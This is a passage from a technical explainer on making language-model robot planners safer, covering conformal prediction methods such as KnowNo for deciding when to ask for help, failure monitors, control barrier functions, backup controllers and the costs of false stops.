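With 99 calibration cases and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the developers take the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.88, the cutoff is 0.12. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both enter the set and the robot asks for help. If only the plastic bowl is there and the model gives it 0.94, no other option can reach 0.12, so the robot acts.

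The method works because, if a new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right action's probability reaches the cutoff. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives right actions low probabilities during calibration, which lowers the cutoff, enlarges the sets and makes the robot ask for help more often.

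A smaller allowance requires more cases. The minimum is 99 cases for an allowance of 1% and 999 for an allowance of one error in 1,000. At that minimum, the worst of the cases sets the cutoff. With fewer cases, k is larger than N, and the set must include every option to keep the guarantee.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. They normally collect only one, and with 99 cases the true rate for that set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the allowance until they could be 99% sure that their set would meet the target.

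Errors compound over a task with several steps, so Ren and colleagues score each past task by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. The resulting guarantee covers the whole task.

### Success and help in the 2023 experiments

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google language model, in simulation and on real robots. In one experiment, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, and the model had information about only some of those tastes. In another, a mobile robot picked up or disposed of objects in an office kitchen.

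| Task | Target | Success with KnowNo | Success without help | How often KnowNo asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 76% | 51% | 67% of decisions |

Asking for help raised success greatly, but the robot needed help at least once in 92% of the 50 sorting runs. A simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, produced equally good plans but asked for help on 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen decisions.

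In the kitchen, success was nine points below the target. The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action, not its ability to carry it out, so physical failures such as dropped objects probably explain much of the gap.

In another test, run without a robot, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B, which made its probabilities less useful. KnowNo still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time.

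Current planners are far more capable than earlier ones and should need less help with reasoning, but they can't remove the ambiguity in an instruction. If two bowls fit the instruction and the person has one in mind, even a better planner has to request clarification or guess.

### Robot teams and smaller models

Planning for a team of robots is harder because each option has to specify an action for every robot. If each of 15 robots has 28 possible actions, there are about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, far too many to score. KnowNo has the model list a few options instead, but Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, found that this works poorly for large teams. When GPT-3.5 listed four options, they included a valid one at 95% of planning steps for a single robot but only 20% for ten robots. Their own method selects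 actions one robot at a time, taking account of the actions already selected.

With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, the method produced correct plans for 94.6% of 110 simulated household missions and asked a person about 4.4% of decisions. With a target of 95%, it produced correct plans for 96.6% of missions and asked about 8.1% of decisions. With the smaller Llama 2 7B, it asked about 25% of decisions at the 90% target and 40% at the 95% target. These rates of asking for help are much lower than KnowNo's, partly because the missions, such as taking a tomato to the sink, were more explicit.

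A robot in the team can also ask its teammates to choose again in a different order before it asks a person. In two of five cases that the researchers examined, this left a single action in the set. In one of those two, the robot had been unsure whether to go to a water bottle or to the closed fridge that contained it.

Training can also reduce the need for help. In *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), a small model guided an agent around a simulated grid using six basic actions. Before training, the model confidently chose a wrong action for every test question. To meet a 95% target, every set had to include all six actions, so the agent asked for help at every step. Ordinary training on correct plans cut requests to 12.7% of steps, and adding a penalty for sets with more than one action cut them to 9.7%.

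### Robots that move without a written plan

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever action it picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption by applying conformal prediction to movements the robot can produce. The system generates ten possible movement sequences, predicts the outcome of each with a learned simulator, and has a language model describe the outcomes. A second model scores the descriptions along with a "none of the above" option.

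If one movement remains in the set, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct its movement, then learns from the correction. This distinguishes an unclear instruction, which the user can fix with a sentence, from a lack of skill, which takes much more of a person's time to fix.

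When a real robot arm put a cup into a "clean" or "dirty" bin, people controlled it for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version that never asked. The experiments used robot models that don't take language as input, but Yuan and colleagues expect the method to work with vision-language-action models too. The method's guarantee depends on the descriptions being true, so errors in the simulator or the describing model can undermine it.

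*SAFE* (2025) applies conformal prediction directly to vision-language-action models. A small network reads the model's internal activity throughout a task and computes a failure score. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. For example, the detector flagged a failure when OpenVLA missed a grasp but continued to the placing movement.

The guarantee in *SAFE* is very different from KnowNo's. *SAFE* calibrates its threshold on successful runs so that no more than a chosen share of them will trigger a false alarm, but it sets no limit on missed failures. On simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, so it still scored many failing runs much like successful ones.

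Researchers are still extending these methods. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on *SAFE* to study detection when a robot's surroundings differ from those in the calibration runs. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal sets to the individual moves of a robot searching for an object in an unfamiliar place. Earlier methods were mostly used only to decide when to stop searching.

### What the guarantee covers

A 90% guarantee is an average over all the situations a robot meets. If 95% of its tasks are routine and 5% involve knives or medicines, it could fail on 8% of the routine tasks and 48% of the dangerous ones and still have an overall error rate of 10%. Developers can calibrate separately for dangerous tasks, but they then need enough cases of each kind.

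The new situations must also resemble the calibration cases. Developers who calibrate in tidy test kitchens have no guarantee for a cluttered one, though the method may still work there. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros tested their trained model on 80 missions with new objects and a different grid, and it achieved 98.1% against a target of 95%. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one new setting, and the theory doesn't guarantee the same in others.

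KnowNo's proof also assumes that the list of objects is accurate and that the person always answers correctly. If the camera system misses the metal bowl, the model's uncertainty won't account for it. A person who answers dozens of questions a day will sometimes pick the wrong option, and each mistake adds to the error rate.

### When the only action in the set is wrong

When the household robot is told to put the knives in the dishwasher in a kitchen without one, the right choice is E, because none of the listed actions will work. If the model gives 0.95 to "put the knives in the dishwasher" and 0.02 to E, only the dishwasher action reaches the cutoff of 0.12, so the robot goes ahead without asking for help. The guarantee still holds, because it allows the set to omit the right action in 10% of cases, and this is one of them.

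As long as the person answers correctly, KnowNo takes a wrong action only when its set contains a single action and that action is wrong, because the robot then acts without asking for help. If the set contains two wrong actions, the robot asks and the person halts it.

The error rate among actions taken without asking for help can be much higher than the allowed rate. In the office kitchen, KnowNo was allowed a 15% error rate and asked for help with 67 of every 100 decisions. If all 15 permitted errors fell among the other 33, 45% of the actions it took without asking would be wrong. This is the worst case the guarantee allows, not a rate that Ren and colleagues measured.

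Calibration easily detects a model that is confidently wrong all the time, as the untrained model in *CoFineLLM* was. Occasional confident errors are harder to handle. Suppose the model gives the right action a probability of only 0.01 in 5 of the 99 calibration cases. Those five have the highest scores, in positions 95 to 99, so they have no effect on a cutoff taken from position 90. If the developers reduce the allowance to 4%, the probability cutoff, now taken from position 96, drops to 0.01. Many more options then enter the sets, so the robot asks for help with a large share of its ordinary tasks. Better confidence estimates would ease this trade-off, but they too are weakest on mistakes a model makes consistently.

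### Limits outside the model

An *independent check* is a test or limit that something other than the model applies to the model's output. It does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can stop a confident error as easily as an uncertain one.

The simplest independent limit is a fixed list of permitted actions. The robots in Wang, He and Kantaros's study could choose from only 28 combinations of an action and an object, so the model could not invent a skill that a robot lacked. A list can also leave out dangerous actions that a robot never needs, such as turning on a stove.

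A plan check tests whether each step is possible in the room as the sensors report it. Before the step "put the knives in the dishwasher", it would confirm that a dishwasher is on the object list, that its door is open, and that the gripper is holding something. This takes a few lines of ordinary code and would reject most of the goals involving missing objects that Chakraborty and colleagues counted.

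Formal safety rules specify what must never happen, in a language precise enough for software to test. One of Wang, He and Kantaros's missions included the instruction that "Robot 1 should never pick up a knife", which their system relied on the language model to follow. A separate program could instead enforce it by rejecting any plan in which robot 1 picks up a knife, regardless of the model's confidence.

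Rules about distance can apply to the movement itself. A *control barrier function* measures how far a machine is from breaking a safety limit. If the limit is to stay 2 centimetres away from a bottle, the function h is the distance to the bottle minus 2 centimetres. At every step, the software requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the arm is 12 centimetres from the bottle, h is 10. With γ at 0.2, h can't fall below 8, so the arm may move at most 2 centimetres closer in that step, then 1.6 in the next. It slows as it approaches and never crosses the limit. When the model commands a movement that breaks the rule, the software substitutes the closest one that doesn't.

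*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such filters as fast to compute and notes that researchers have added them to vision-language-action models to prevent collisions. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a filter adjusted whole chunks of movement on a real robot, and the arm went around a bottle and finished its task. The standard formula has a slack term, which lets the software break the limit slightly when no movement satisfies it. A developer who needs an absolute limit has to remove that term and decide what the arm should do when no movement is permitted.

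Limits on speed and force reduce the damage from errors that nothing else catches. Halving a robot arm's speed cuts its energy in a collision to a quarter. Many infusion pumps similarly limit doses, using a drug library with a soft limit, which a nurse can override after a warning, and a hard limit, which the nurse can't override at the pump.

A backup controller takes over when the main one is about to take the device outside the range of safe conditions. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s and 2000s. A complex controller normally runs the device, while a much simpler one, which engineers can test thoroughly or prove correct, stands by. A third component must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the device safe. If a mobile robot travels at 1 metre a second, needs 0.4 metres to brake and takes a tenth of a second to react, the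 switch must happen at least half a metre before the obstacle.

### The missing dishwasher, check by check

Whether these measures stop the dishwasher plan depends on the object list. The table compares a correct list with one in which the camera system has mislabelled a dark cupboard as a dishwasher.

| Check | No dishwasher on the list | Cupboard listed as a dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Asks only if another option reaches the cutoff | Probably acts without asking |
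| Permitted actions | Pass the plan, since loading a dishwasher is a normal task | Pass the plan |
| Plan compared with sensed objects | Rejects the plan | Passes the plan |
| Rule that knives go only in a drawer, a knife block or a dishwasher | Passes the plan | Passes the plan |
| Force limit | Stops the arm if it presses hard on a wall | Doesn't react if the arm puts the knives down gently |
| Backup controller | Takes over if the arm is about to hit the wall | Has no reason to take over |

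A simple plan check prevents the error before the robot moves if the list is correct. If the list mislabels the cupboard, however, the plan may pass every check, leaving the knives loose in the cupboard. Checking the plan against a list of appliances that the householder confirmed during setup would catch this error, because that list doesn't come from the camera.

### Permitted mistakes and shared faults

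A check enforces only the rules its designers wrote. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, a washing machine was missing, and a planner made turning on the shower its goal instead. That goal would have passed a plan check and any collision or force limit. Similarly, a pump with a hard limit of 100 mg for a drug will accept 50 mg for a patient who should get 5 mg.

A check needs the person's goal to catch such errors. Software could compare the goal with the instruction and request help whenever the objects named in them don't match. That would stop the shower, but it would also trigger needless requests when someone says "bucket" and the list uses "pail".

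Several checks may also fail together because they use the same faulty information. Reliability engineers call this *common-cause failure*. Suppose that a robot confirms each object with two detectors, and each is wrong once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent and always agree when they coincide, both confirm the same wrong object once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's errors come from a shared cause, such as a smeared lens. The chance that both are wrong becomes

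0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 times in 10,000. Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of the second detector. A developer therefore gains more from a different kind of sensor, such as a force sensor or a switch on the door, than from another program that reads the same image.

Checks with different weaknesses can complement each other. The monitor in *OGAM* (2026) tracks which object a vision-language-action model attends to, and it stopped 87–100% of failing runs, depending on the model. In most of the failures it didn't catch, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. A sensor that measures the gripper's opening could catch many of those failures, but it wouldn't detect a firm grasp on the wrong object.

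### When stopping does harm

Stopping is usually safe for a robotic arm moving over an empty table, but in other situations it can cause an accident. An arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, and one that freezes may keep a person's hand pinned. A ventilator cannot safely stop while the patient depends on it.

Industrial safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A machine can cut the power at once, brake under control and then cut the power, or brake and keep the power on to hold its position. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil needs the last kind, followed by a backup routine that puts the pan down. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each stage of a task.

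Stopping also has a cost when the alarm is false. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it responds to each alarm by resetting and starting again. In simplified form, the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate is

f = p/(1 − p) × S/C

where p is the share of runs that fail, S is the average saving per failed run from stopping early, and C is the extra cost of interrupting a run that would have succeeded. If 10% of runs fail, each early stop saves a quarter of the cost of a reset, and each false alarm costs one full reset, then f is about 2.8%.

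In simulated tests of two strong vision-language-action models, the limit was 2.0–3.3% even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. Real monitors did worse. None of those compared beat never stopping the robot early, and one tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate used more resources per completed task than that baseline. Stopping early might still be worthwhile at the 3–5% false-stop rate in *OGAM* if the robot fails more often, since the limit rises with p.

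This calculation includes only time and resets. Every failure in the tests ended when the robot ran out of time, and none could hurt anyone or break anything. If a failure could injure someone, S is much larger and many more false alarms are acceptable.

The response to an alarm matters as much as its timing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved each simulated run at many points and replayed it from those points with different responses. For OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of 66 failed runs had any point from which continuing gave the robot a reasonable chance of success. When the robot could also pause, lower and release what it was holding, back away and try again, the number rose to 34. The same manoeuvre made success less likely in some other tests, so developers need to test a recovery routine on each robot and task before connecting it to an alarm.
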